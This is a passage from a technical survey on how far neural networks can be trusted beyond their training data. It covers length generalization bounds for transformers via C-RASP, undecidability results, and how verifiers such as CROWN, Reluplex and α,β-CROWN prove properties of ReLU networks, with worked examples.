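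The 56.3% is therefore the share of distant points whose answers the training data determine once we accept the period, not an accuracy. On those points the formula's error was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. A group of six ordinary networks had an error of 4.43, and the disagreement between them was less than a quarter of that, so it gave little warning of the error. Distance from the training data was also misleading, because the points whose answers the data determine were further away on average (1.16) than the rest (0.82).

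The share also depends on how much we assume. If we don't assume the period, the data determine the values at none of the distant points. If we assume the period and also that the function changes sign after half a period, as a sine does, the data determine the values at all of them, because the training range of u is 3.84 long, which is more than the half period of 3.14.

### Built-in symmetries and physical laws

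Designers can build a known rule into a network. Suppose the right answer depends only on the distance r from the origin. A network that calculates r = √(x² + y²) and passes only r to its trained part returns the same output at every angle for a given r, whatever its weights are. If the task has this symmetry, the error is also the same at every angle, so any bound on the error that we establish along one direction holds in every direction.

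Rocha and colleagues tested this with the function 1/r². A group of networks with the symmetry built in had an error of 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at angles missing from the training data. At unseen distances the error rose to 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks. The symmetry constrains how the output varies with angle, but the networks still had to learn from examples how it varies with distance. Rocha and colleagues propose a general rule for inspecting architectures, that an output has the limits of every fitted part used to compute it.

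Building a symmetry into the architecture can guarantee mistakes if the task lacks that symmetry. For example, a digit classifier whose answer never changes when the image is rotated can't tell a 6 from a 9.

Physical laws can work in the same way. A Hamiltonian neural network learns a single function H(q, p) of an object's position q and momentum p, and calculates the motion from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

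The rate of change of H along the motion is then (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero for any weights. Rocha and colleagues therefore describe energy as exactly conserved, even though the predicted path can be wrong. But the proof applies to the learned H, which may differ from the object's true energy. A simulation in finite time steps also usually conserves the learned H only approximately.

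Adding a law to the loss constrains a network less than building it into the architecture. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that physics-informed networks extrapolate poorly even with the governing equations in the loss. The loss penalizes violations only at the points used in training, so it doesn't force the network to obey the equations elsewhere.

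### Extrapolating approximately

A model can also be useful without being exact. If the true rule is 2x and training produces 2.01x, the error is half a per cent at every distance. The form of the rule has to be right here, but its constant only has to be close.

Even when a model has the wrong form, we can bound its error if we know enough about the process. Suppose a line matches the value and slope of the target at x = 3, and the target's second derivative is never larger than 2 in size. Then, beyond x = 3, the line is off by at most (x − 3)², which is 0.01 at x = 3.1 and 49 at x = 10. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions* also gives an upper bound on the extrapolation error that needs no samples from the new region.

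The exactness criterion is therefore too strong as a claim about useful answers. As a claim about exact answers at every distance from the training data, it is nearly true by definition, because a model that gives such answers computes the same function as the process. Even then, the model's structure can differ from the process's, just as two sorting programs can take completely different steps and always return the same list.

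*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves an approximate guarantee for inputs of any size. The task is to find the shortest distance from a starting point to each point in a road network. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this in rounds. In each round, for every point, it adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting road, then keeps the smallest of these sums and the point's own current distance. The paper's neural network has the "keep the smallest" step built in, so its ReLU parts only have to learn the addition, which is linear.

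They trained the network on a few small graphs with a loss that adds a fixed penalty for every non-zero weight. The theorem requires this penalty to be small enough and the loss to be within ε of its minimum, with ε smaller than the penalty. Every distance the network computes, on any graph, is then within a factor of 1 ± Mε of what the same number of Bellman–Ford rounds would give, where M is the number of points in the training graphs that can be reached from the start. With M = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the error is at most 1%. The proof also gives the minimum loss, so anyone can check whether a trained network is close enough for the guarantee to apply. A low enough training loss therefore bounds the error on graphs of every size, although training loss normally guarantees nothing about data from new sources.

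Gradient descent can't directly minimize a count of non-zero weights, so in the experiments Nerem and colleagues penalized the total size of the weights instead. They report that the resulting network still met the theorem's conditions. It computes two rounds at a time. On random graphs with 1,000 points, its average relative error was 0.0035, compared with 0.0183 for a network trained without the penalty. After three runs in a row, or six rounds, the error was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

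## Inputs longer than any seen in training

Networks that process text accept strings of any length, but the strings they are trained on always have a maximum length. Every longer string is out of distribution, and correct behaviour on such strings is called length generalization. Whether training examples can guarantee this depends on which rules the network can compute and how long a string must be before two of those rules give different answers.

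### A small language for counting

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each symbol of a string into a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of the lists at that position and earlier ones, with weights calculated from the lists themselves. A small network of ReLU or similar units then processes each average. The same constants apply at every position, so the string can have any length.

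Averages are enough to compare counts. If each a contributes 1, each b contributes −1, and all positions get equal attention, the average is positive exactly when there are more a's than b's.

C-RASP is a small programming language for rules of this kind. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, define a program as a list of rules that take a value at each position of a string. A rule can check which symbol is at the position, count the positions so far where another rule holds, add, subtract or compare counts, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The program accepts a string if its last rule is true at the last position. The program for "more a's than b's" is

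A := count(a)

B := count(b)

ACCEPT := A > B

For the string abaab, A ends at 3 and B at 2, so the program accepts.

Counts can also be nested. To check that brackets match, a program keeps a running count of opening and closing brackets and marks every position where there have been more closing than opening brackets so far. It accepts if the two totals are equal and the number of marked positions is zero. This program has depth two, because it counts positions that it found by comparing other counts.

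C-RASP programs accept exactly the same sets of strings as transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. A program's depth matches the transformer's number of layers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* to turn theorems about programs into theorems about transformers.

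### Rules that differ only on long strings

Suppose we change the last line of the program to

ACCEPT := A > B and A < 1000

The new rule differs from the old one only on strings with at least 1,000 a's and more a's than b's. The shortest such string is 1,000 a's, so the two rules agree on every string shorter than 1,000 characters. There are about 10³⁰¹ of those strings, and a learner that had seen the right answer for every one still couldn't tell which rule was correct. Replacing 1,000 with 1,000,000 adds only three digits to the program but makes the shortest string that separates the rules a thousand times longer.

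Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define the length complexity of a set of rules as the smallest length N such that any two different rules in the set disagree on some string of length N or less. For the two rules above, it is 1,000. They study sets that contain every rule with a program up to a certain size. If a learner sees the right answers for all strings up to length N, only one rule in the set fits them, and the learner can find it by trying programs in order of size and returning the first that fits. If the learner sees only shorter strings, at least two rules in the set give the same answers on all of them, so any learner would be wrong about one of those rules.

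The limit on program size is necessary. Without it, the right program could always turn out to be a slightly longer one that caps the number of a's at a million. A 1967 result by E. Mark Gold implies that a learner which tries programs in order will eventually settle on the right rule, but the learner can't tell when it has done so.

For some sets of rules, the right answers for short strings are enough to identify the rule. A finite automaton moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a string, and Chen and colleagues show that strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough to identify any automaton with up to c states. For example, an automaton needs two states to check whether the number of a's is even, so the right answers for the seven strings of length two or less, including the empty string, identify this rule among two-state automata that read a's and b's.

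For C-RASP, Chen and colleagues prove bounds in two restricted cases. The first covers simple one-layer programs that compare the number of a's with a fixed fraction of the string's length, plus or minus a constant. If no number in the programs is larger than T, strings of length on the order of T² are enough to tell two such programs apart. The reason is easiest to see when the constant is zero. Two different fractions with denominators up to T differ by at least 1/T², so in a string of T² symbols some number of a's passes one program's threshold but not the other's. The second case is a class of two-layer programs with K counts in the first layer and no constant offsets, such as the 4 in "at most 4 more a's than b's". Here the bound on length is T to a power that grows at most in proportion to K.

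### Why two layers have no computable bound

Yang and colleagues prove that, when offsets are allowed, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of a two-layer program. A sufficient length exists for every size because there are only finitely many programs of that size, but it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

The proof relies on a simpler question, whether a given program accepts any string at all. Yang and colleagues show that no algorithm can answer this question for every program. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length, we could answer it with a finite test. We would compare a program P with one that rejects everything by running P on every string up to the sufficient length for programs of their size. If P rejected them all, the two programs would have to agree on all longer strings too, so P would accept nothing. Therefore no algorithm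 can calculate a sufficient length.

To show this, they translate Diophantine equations (polynomial equations whose unknowns must be whole numbers) into programs. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

Any Diophantine equation breaks down into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z. A string represents a value of x by containing that many x's. A program can check addition directly, by requiring that count(x) + count(y) = count(z). Multiplication is harder, because C-RASP can't multiply two counts. For 3 × 2 = 6, the string is

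xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

The string xxxzzzyZZZYzzzyZZZY contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The program requires the x's to come first, y and Y to alternate, each z to come before a y, and each Z to come between a y and the next Y. At every y, count(z) − count(Z) must equal count(x). At every Y, and at the end, count(z) must equal count(Z). There is therefore one run of z's for each y, and each run has as many z's as there are x's. Counts in C-RASP never go down, so the program uses the Z's to cancel the z's from earlier runs and measure each new run separately.

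The full program joins the strings for all the steps with separators and requires each variable to have the same count in every step. It accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution, and its depth is only two.

A short program can check whether a string represents a solution to x³ + y³ = z³ + 42. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found the first known solution in 2019. Its numbers have 17 digits, and a string that represents it has more than 10⁵⁰ symbols. Nobody has seen this program behave differently from one that rejects everything on any string that a computer could process.

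A learner can still get long strings right without a computable bound. If the correct rule is "more a's than b's", a learner that prefers short programs will probably find it from short strings. But we have no general way to calculate the length at which we could be certain that it had found the rule.

The theorem doesn't contradict the two-layer bound of Chen and colleagues, which covers only a restricted class of programs. Those programs can't check that brackets match and stay within a fixed nesting depth, such as four, but ordinary two-layer C-RASP programs can. Yang and colleagues also discuss a bound by Zachary Izzo and colleagues for certain two-layer transformers. That bound assumes that the calculations between attention layers never magnify a difference between two inputs. The equations require testing whether two counts are exactly equal, which seems to need a calculation that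 breaks this assumption because its output jumps when its input changes slightly.

### What rounding changes

Computers round the numbers used in attention. Suppose a transformer gives n positions equal attention and stores each attention weight with eight binary places, rounding down. Once n is more than 256, every weight is less than 1/256 and becomes zero. A transformer with this kind of rounding can count only up to some limit, which depends on its size and precision. It might be able to check that a string has at least 1,000 a's, but it can't check whether there are more a's than b's in strings of every length.

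Yang and colleagues show that these fixed-precision transformers match a fragment of C-RASP in which programs can add counts and compare the sum with a constant, but can't subtract one count from another. For this fragment, the length complexity is at most exponential in the size of the program. The proof rewrites each program as a set of conditions about whether something has occurred earlier in the string. This makes the program at most exponentially longer. If any string meets such conditions, the shortest one that does has a length at most polynomial in the size of the rewritten program.

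No smaller bound is possible in general. A program that accepts only the string of exactly one million a's needs 20 binary digits to store that number, and each further digit doubles the length it can specify. Similarly, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. With p = 32, a learner would see only rejections until the strings had more than four billion symbols.

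### Fewer but longer training strings

These bounds assume that the learner sees every string up to some length, but real training data are a sample. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how many random strings a learner needs and how long they should be.

One proof compares a trained fixed-precision transformer with a second transformer that defines the right answers. As the two read a string, their combined state can change only a limited number of times, because neither can reverse an earlier change. If C is an upper limit on the number of changes, and the two transformers agree on every string up to length C, then they agree on all strings.

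In a random string over an alphabet of s letters, each new letter has at least a 1/s chance of causing the next change, if any remain. With two letters and C = 20, as few as one in a million strings of length 20 may go through all the changes, but at least half of strings of length 40 do. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of training strings the bound requires by a factor of more than 500,000.

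The result is a statistical guarantee for random strings of every greater length. It still holds when the source of the strings changes because the two transformers have usually stopped changing state by the end of a long enough training string, so extra letters rarely reveal anything new. The guarantee doesn't cover every long string, and human-written text is far from random.

Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary 32-bit transformers with a standard form of gradient descent and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. They kept only the runs in which the transformer got every training example right. One task was to detect whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared. When the training strings were longer, far fewer were needed, as predicted. Tasks that require a larger transformer needed more and longer training strings. The size of the transformer being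 trained mattered little, although the theoretical bounds increase with it. At normal precision, the constants in the bounds are too large to give realistic numbers for particular tasks.

### Checking a transformer on strings of every length

The difficulty of deciding whether anything is accepted also limits what we can prove about a transformer whose weights we have. For example, to check that a transformer accepts a file only if a value follows every key, we have to find out whether it accepts any string that breaks this rule. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer of a kind common in theoretical work, whether it accepts any string, even if the number of bits used for each number grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power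 of Transformers*, prove that the problem is undecidable even for transformers with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the symbols. Their proof too uses Diophantine equations.

If the transformer accepts a string that breaks the requirement, we will eventually find it by trying all strings in order of length. If there is no such string, the search never ends, and no algorithm can detect this in every case. But an algorithm can still determine whether such a string exists for many of the transformers or programs that people care about.

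Jiang and colleagues built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP programs, although the general problem is also undecidable for these programs. The verifier translates a program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and passes the result to an existing checker. The checker can prove that two programs accept the same strings at every length, much as induction proves that schoolbook addition is correct for numbers of every length. Jiang and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that finds C-RASP programs from examples. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total for each benchmark. However, the proofs apply only to the programs, and existing methods for translating transformers into C-RASP work only for idealised transformers.

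Limiting the input length makes the problem decidable for any transformer, because there are only finitely many strings to check. There can still be far too many to check one by one. With 50,000 possible symbols, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of length 100.

Fixed precision also makes the problem decidable without limiting the input length, but the problem can remain extremely hard. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study transformers in which attention selects a single position instead of averaging. These can find the most recent b in a string of any length, which averages with rounded weights can't do. Such a transformer can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ with a size polynomial in N. For N = 10, that count is about 10³⁰⁸, and the shortest string the transformer accepts can be similarly long.

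### What gradient training does on longer inputs

The ideal learners in these theorems search through every possible program or set of weights for one that fits the training data. Gradient descent changes one set of weights in small steps, and the result can depend on the starting weights and the learning rate. It can't distinguish rules that agree on all its training data any better than an ideal learner can, so the impossibility results apply to it too. But gradient descent may fail even when an ideal learner would succeed with strings of the same length. Only experiments can show which rules it tends to find.

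Researchers have conjectured that trained transformers generalize to longer strings on exactly those rules that C-RASP can express. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) tested this conjecture on 125 rules that finite automata can check. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for the rules in C-RASP, but usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols for the others.

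Two of the rules look almost identical. One accepts strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other accepts strings made of ab and aabb. C-RASP can express only the first, and transformers generalized very differently on the two. Under the second rule, a block that has begun with aab must continue with b, but a block that has begun with a single a can continue with either letter. In both cases, the string so far has one more a than b, so the program needs another way to tell them apart. Totals over the whole string don't provide one, because any number of blocks of either kind may have come before. Under the first rule, each b that puts the b's one ahead of the a's must be followed by one that puts them two ahead, so comparing the totals of these two kinds of b shows how far the bbaa block has got.

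These results are better evidence of what training can achieve than of what it usually achieves. For each rule, the researchers trained up to 1,000 transformers from different starting weights until five were perfect at the training lengths, and the main comparison uses the best of those. They also removed the position information that most language models receive. The conjecture is also incomplete, since Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues found that transformers can learn to check whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's, which C-RASP can't express.

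Results on arithmetic have long been mixed. Yang and Bergsträßer describe an experiment from 2021 in which language models with up to three billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, study looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more steps for longer inputs. In their arithmetic task, the network starts with a number and multiplies it by each number in a list in turn, adding 1 after each multiplication and working modulo a fixed number. Modulo 5, with a start of 2 and the list 3, 4, the first step gives 7, which becomes 2, and the next gives 9, which becomes 4. Training supplies only the final answers. The researchers also used tasks that require following chains of states or of links between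 entities.

Both designs the researchers studied worked on inputs longer than those in training but became unreliable at greater lengths. The detailed measurements come from the task with linked entities, where training chains had at most 11 steps. At step 14, one design moved to the correct entity 93.8% of the time. That fell to 9.4% when the researchers replaced the internal state that marks the next link as unused. Adding back a signal they had measured at earlier steps restored the 93.8%, which is good evidence that the network was reusing the same computation beyond its training range. But the networks rarely corrected their errors. If each step is right 99% of the time and no errors are corrected, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time.

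Liang and colleagues also found that networks can give right answers on longer inputs without representing every intermediate result. The arithmetic task allows a shortcut because a 0 in the list makes the result of that step 1, whatever happened before. If the list consists of random numbers from 0 to 4, a network that ignores everything except the last 20 numbers would be right more than 98% of the time at any length. It would fail mainly on lists with no 0 near the end, which a random test seldom includes.

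## How a verifier proves a property for every input in a region

A ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs is easier to analyse than a transformer that accepts strings of any length, because its function has only finitely many linear pieces. An algorithm could check a property piece by piece and eventually finish. For most networks this would take far too long, so a practical verifier tries to prove or refute the property on many pieces at once.

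### Searching for a counterexample

A property that covers a whole region is false exactly when the region contains a counterexample, so we can prove it by showing that none exists. For local robustness around a picture of a cat, a counterexample is a picture within the set distance of the original for which some other class scores at least as high as "cat". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each of the competition's specifications describes a counterexample. A verifier has to find an input that fits the description or show that there is none.

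A verifier can return "proved", a counterexample or "unknown". Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "proved". A complete verifier never returns "unknown", and every violation it reports is real. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Completeness often takes more time than is available, so people usually run complete verifiers with a time limit.

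### Bounding the output

Most verifiers begin by calculating limits that the output can't exceed. Take the function

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x between 0 and 3. Up to x = 1 the second unit is off and g(x) is x. Beyond that, g(x) is x − (x − 1), which is 1. So the true range of g runs from 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in the calculation with a range:

- x is between 0 and 3, so ReLU(x) is between 0 and 3.
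- x − 1 is between −1 and 2, so ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 2.
- g(x) is therefore at least 0 − 2 = −2 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

These bounds are true but loose. For g to be 3, x would have to be 3 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs.

Linear bounds avoid the problem by keeping x in the formulas. The first unit's sum is never negative here, so ReLU(x) is simply x. The second unit is undecided, meaning that its sum can be negative or positive within the region. Its graph is flat up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 1, reaching a height of 2 at x = 3. The straight chord between the two ends of the graph has height 2x/3 and never falls below it. The line x − 1 never rises above it. So

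x − 1 ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 2x/3.

Subtracting each part from x reverses the inequalities:

x − 2x/3 ≤ g(x) ≤ x − (x − 1).

The left side is x/3, which is at least 0, and the right side is 1. The bounds are now 0 and 1, exactly the true range.

In general, let z be an undecided unit's sum, with a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value u. The chord is u(z − l)/(u − l), and any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for the unit. The choice of α greatly affects how tight the resulting bound on the network is, but not whether it is true. For g, the upper bound is x − α(x − 1), whose largest value between 0 and 3 is 3 − 2α, which is 1 for α = 1 and 3 for α = 0.

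For a network with several layers, the CROWN method starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. It replaces each unit with one of its two lines, which is a function of the previous layer's units, and repeats this layer by layer until it has a linear function of the inputs. If each input has its own range, this function is smallest when every input is at one end of its range, so the minimum is easy to calculate. Drawing the lines requires l and u for every undecided unit, which the verifier can find by treating that unit as the output.

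Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, work through a classifier with two inputs and a score for each of two classes:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5

B = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1

At the input (0.3, 0.4) the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, so the classifier chooses the first class. We want to prove that it still does when each input changes by up to 0.3. Interval arithmetic puts A between 0.6 and 2.3, and B between −1.3 and 1.6. These ranges overlap, so comparing them proves nothing. But A is lowest when x₁ + x₂ is small, while B is highest when x₁ + x₂ is large. We can take account of this by bounding the difference:

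A − B = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The sum x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.3, and the last term is never negative. The difference is therefore at least 0.2, so the classifier is locally robust at this input.

Linear bounds aren't always exact, even for a network this small. They give A an upper bound of 2.05, which is tighter than 2.3, but its true maximum is 1.8.

### Splitting on undecided units

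Consider the spike that starts at 0, peaks at 1 and ends at 2:

s(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

Its height never exceeds 1. Suppose the specification requires s(x) to be at most 1.2 for every x between 0 and 3. The first unit again equals x, and the other two are undecided. The second is at least α(x − 1), and the third is at most x/3, the height of its chord. This gives

s(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 1) + x/3 = 2α + (4/3 − 2α)x.

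The largest value of the right side is 4 for α = 0 and 2 for α = 1. The best choice is α = 2/3, which removes x and leaves a bound of 4/3. This bound is too loose to prove the specification, and no counterexample exists, so a verifier that stopped here would return "unknown".

Branch and bound continues by splitting the region according to the sign of an undecided unit's sum. If we split on the second unit, the two cases are:

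- The unit is off, so x is at most 1. The third unit is then off too, and s(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- The unit is on, so x is at least 1 and the unit equals x − 1. The third unit's sum is now between −1 and 1, so its chord drops to (x − 1)/2. Hence s(x) ≤ x − 2(x − 1) + (x − 1)/2 = 1.5 − x/2, which is at most 1.

Both cases meet the specification, so it holds on the whole region. The verifier never had to decide the third unit.

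If the bound for one part is still too loose, the verifier splits that part again on another unit. Once a part has no undecided units left, the network is affine on it, and the verifier can find the exact maximum. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks. With k undecided units there may be up to 2ᵏ parts, so the choice of which unit to split first matters a lot. Most verifiers choose the split they estimate will improve the bounds most. Others divide the input ranges instead of splitting on units. Singh and colleagues note that splitting also improves the bounds for networks with other kinds of unit, but that the general verification problem for those networks is undecidable.

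### Exact encodings

We can also translate the network into constraints without approximating anything, and give the constraints to a solver. A mixed-integer programming solver accepts linear inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Let y be the output of an undecided unit whose sum z is between l and u. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the standard encoding, which adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

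y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ is 0, the first and third inequalities make y zero, and the second then requires z to be at most zero, so the unit is off. If δ is 1, the second and fourth make y equal to z, and the first requires z to be at least zero, so the unit is on.

To prove that g never exceeds 1, we have the solver search for an x between 0 and 3 with x − y > 1, where y is the output of the second unit. If δ is 0, then y is 0 and x is at most 1, so x − y is at most 1. If δ is 1, then y is x − 1, so x − y is exactly 1. Neither case gives a counterexample, which proves the property.

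The solver usually avoids trying every combination of zeros and ones by first allowing each δ to be any number between 0 and 1. This turns the constraints into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The allowed pairs of z and y then fill the triangle between the ReLU graph and its chord. If this looser problem has no solution, there is no counterexample. Otherwise the solver fixes one δ at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case. This is also branch and bound, with linear programs providing the bounds.

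SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers look for values that satisfy a mixture of logical and numerical conditions. In the worst case, a general SMT solver has to try both states of every ReLU unit. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced this work by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Its algorithm stores each unit's sum and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the sum.

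In one example the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All the variables start at 0. The algorithm raises the network's output to 0.5, then raises the first unit's output to match. That unit's sum is still 0, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, and then raises x to 0.5. Finally it lowers the second unit's sum to −0.5, which agrees with that unit's output of 0. All the conditions now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

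This search needed no splits. The algorithm splits on a unit only after correcting it several times, with a limit of five in the experiments. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

### How α,β-CROWN works

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with splitting. Calculating linear bounds mostly involves multiplying matrices, so a graphics processor (GPU) can do it for many parts of the region at once. Linear programs can give tighter bounds but are hard to solve efficiently on a GPU.

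Combining the two methods is harder in a network with many inputs than in the spike example. In that example, the split added the condition that x is at least 1, so we only had to shorten the interval. With many inputs, a split requires some unit's sum to be positive or negative, and the range allowed for each input then depends on the values of the others.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, handle such conditions with Lagrange multipliers. In the second case of the spike example, the upper bound was 1.5 − x/2. Suppose the verifier still let x take any value between 0 and 3. The bound would then be 1.5, which is too high. But x − 1 is never negative in this case, so adding β(x − 1) for any β of at least 0 can only raise the formula, and it is still a valid upper bound. With β = ½ it becomes

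1.5 − x/2 + ½(x − 1) = 1.

The verifier has recovered the right bound without changing the interval.

Multipliers also help detect combinations that can't occur. For the second unit to be off and the third on, x would have to be at most 1 and at least 2. Adding β(1 − x) + β(x − 2) to an upper bound changes it by −β, so the bound falls without limit as β grows. No output can lie below every number, so no input belongs to this part. Wang and colleagues point out that plain CROWN can't detect such parts, so branch and bound with CROWN alone isn't complete. They prove that branch and bound with the multipliers is sound and complete.

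The verifier adjusts all the slopes α and multipliers β together, in small steps that tighten the bound. Every allowed setting gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting after a few steps, or stop splitting early, and the bound will still hold.

Wang and colleagues compared their method, β-CROWN, with an older branch-and-bound verifier that solves linear programs, using 100 properties of an image classifier and a limit of one hour per property. The older verifier took 2,368 seconds on average and examined about 1,000 parts, while β-CROWN took 118 seconds and examined about 208,000. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, linear bounds alone proved local robustness for 16.0% of 1,000 test images. Adding splitting, and mixed-integer programming to find some of the units' ranges, raised this to 69.9%. At most 84.2% could have been robust, because the network misclassified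 the other images or a search found a counterexample, so 14.3% remained undecided.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the current version of α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, and for smaller networks an exact mixed-integer encoding. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that is true for every real input but rules out some of the impossible combinations that the approximation allows. The bound of 4/3 for the spike came from such a combination, with x = 1, the second unit at 0 and the third at 1/3. In reality the third unit's output is never more than half the second's. If we add this inequality, we get

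s(x) ≤ x − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ½ ReLU(x − 1) = x − 1.5 ReLU(x − 1).

The second unit is at least 2(x − 1)/3, so the right side is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the specification without any splits.

### Why the worst case is hard

Some networks will probably defeat every verifier, because verification is at least as hard as a famous problem in logic. The problem is to decide whether we can choose which variables are true so that a formula such as

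(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

comes out true. This problem is called 3-SAT, and each bracket is a clause. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a unit that returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

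ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − b − (1 − c))

ReLU(1 − (1 − b) − c − d)

For example, the first unit returns 1 if a, b and c are all 0, and 0 if at least one of them is 1.

The inputs could also be fractions, which don't stand for true or false, so the network computes ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a) for each input a. This is the distance between a and ½, so it is ½ when a is 0 or 1 and smaller in between.

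The network's output is the sum of these four distances minus the outputs of the three clause units. The distances add up to at most 2, and the clause units are never negative. So the output reaches 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The inputs a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 1 make the formula true, so they give an output of 2. If all the inputs are 0, the first clause is false and the output is 1.

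Suppose a verifier must prove that the output is always less than 2. A counterexample exists exactly when some choice of truth values makes the formula true. A verifier that could always settle such questions quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe there isn't one.

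Katz and colleagues gave the original proof that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange found two gaps in it and repaired both. To force each input x close to 0 or 1, the original proof required

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

to be between 0 and ε, for some very small ε. But at x = ½ both units return 0, so ½ passes. In fact every number between 0 and 1 does.

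The other gap was in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues took the counterexample itself as the proposed solution, but didn't show that it could always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which units are on and which are off. Given this list, linear programming can find a matching counterexample in polynomial time. So if any counterexample exists, there is also one with few enough digits.

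The problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. With more layers, it is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any positive c and d. So limiting networks to a few layers or a few different weights doesn't make verification easy in general.

A counterexample is easy to check, because we only have to run the network on it. Showing that none exists may require a proof that covers an enormous number of parts of the region, and there may be no shorter proof.

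A particular network may still be easy to verify, because NP-completeness describes how the time grows for the hardest networks as they get larger. The function g needed no splits, and the spike needed one. Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification takes only polynomial time if we limit the number of ReLU units. For a given region, the amount of work depends on how many units are undecided. If a network has 10,000 units but only 12 are undecided, there are at most 4,096 parts to check. A smaller region often leaves fewer units undecided.

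Many combinations of on and off may also be impossible. N, the three-unit network from the first section, would have eight combinations if its units switched independently, but they switch on one after another as x increases, so only four occur. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that trained networks are easy to verify either.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

The difficulty of a proof depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes. Between 0 and 3, g is equal to

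1 − ReLU(1 − x).

For this version, interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 1 for 1 − x, 0 to 1 for the unit's output, and 0 to 1 for the result. The simplest method therefore finds the result's exact range, although it gave −2 to 3 for the original version.

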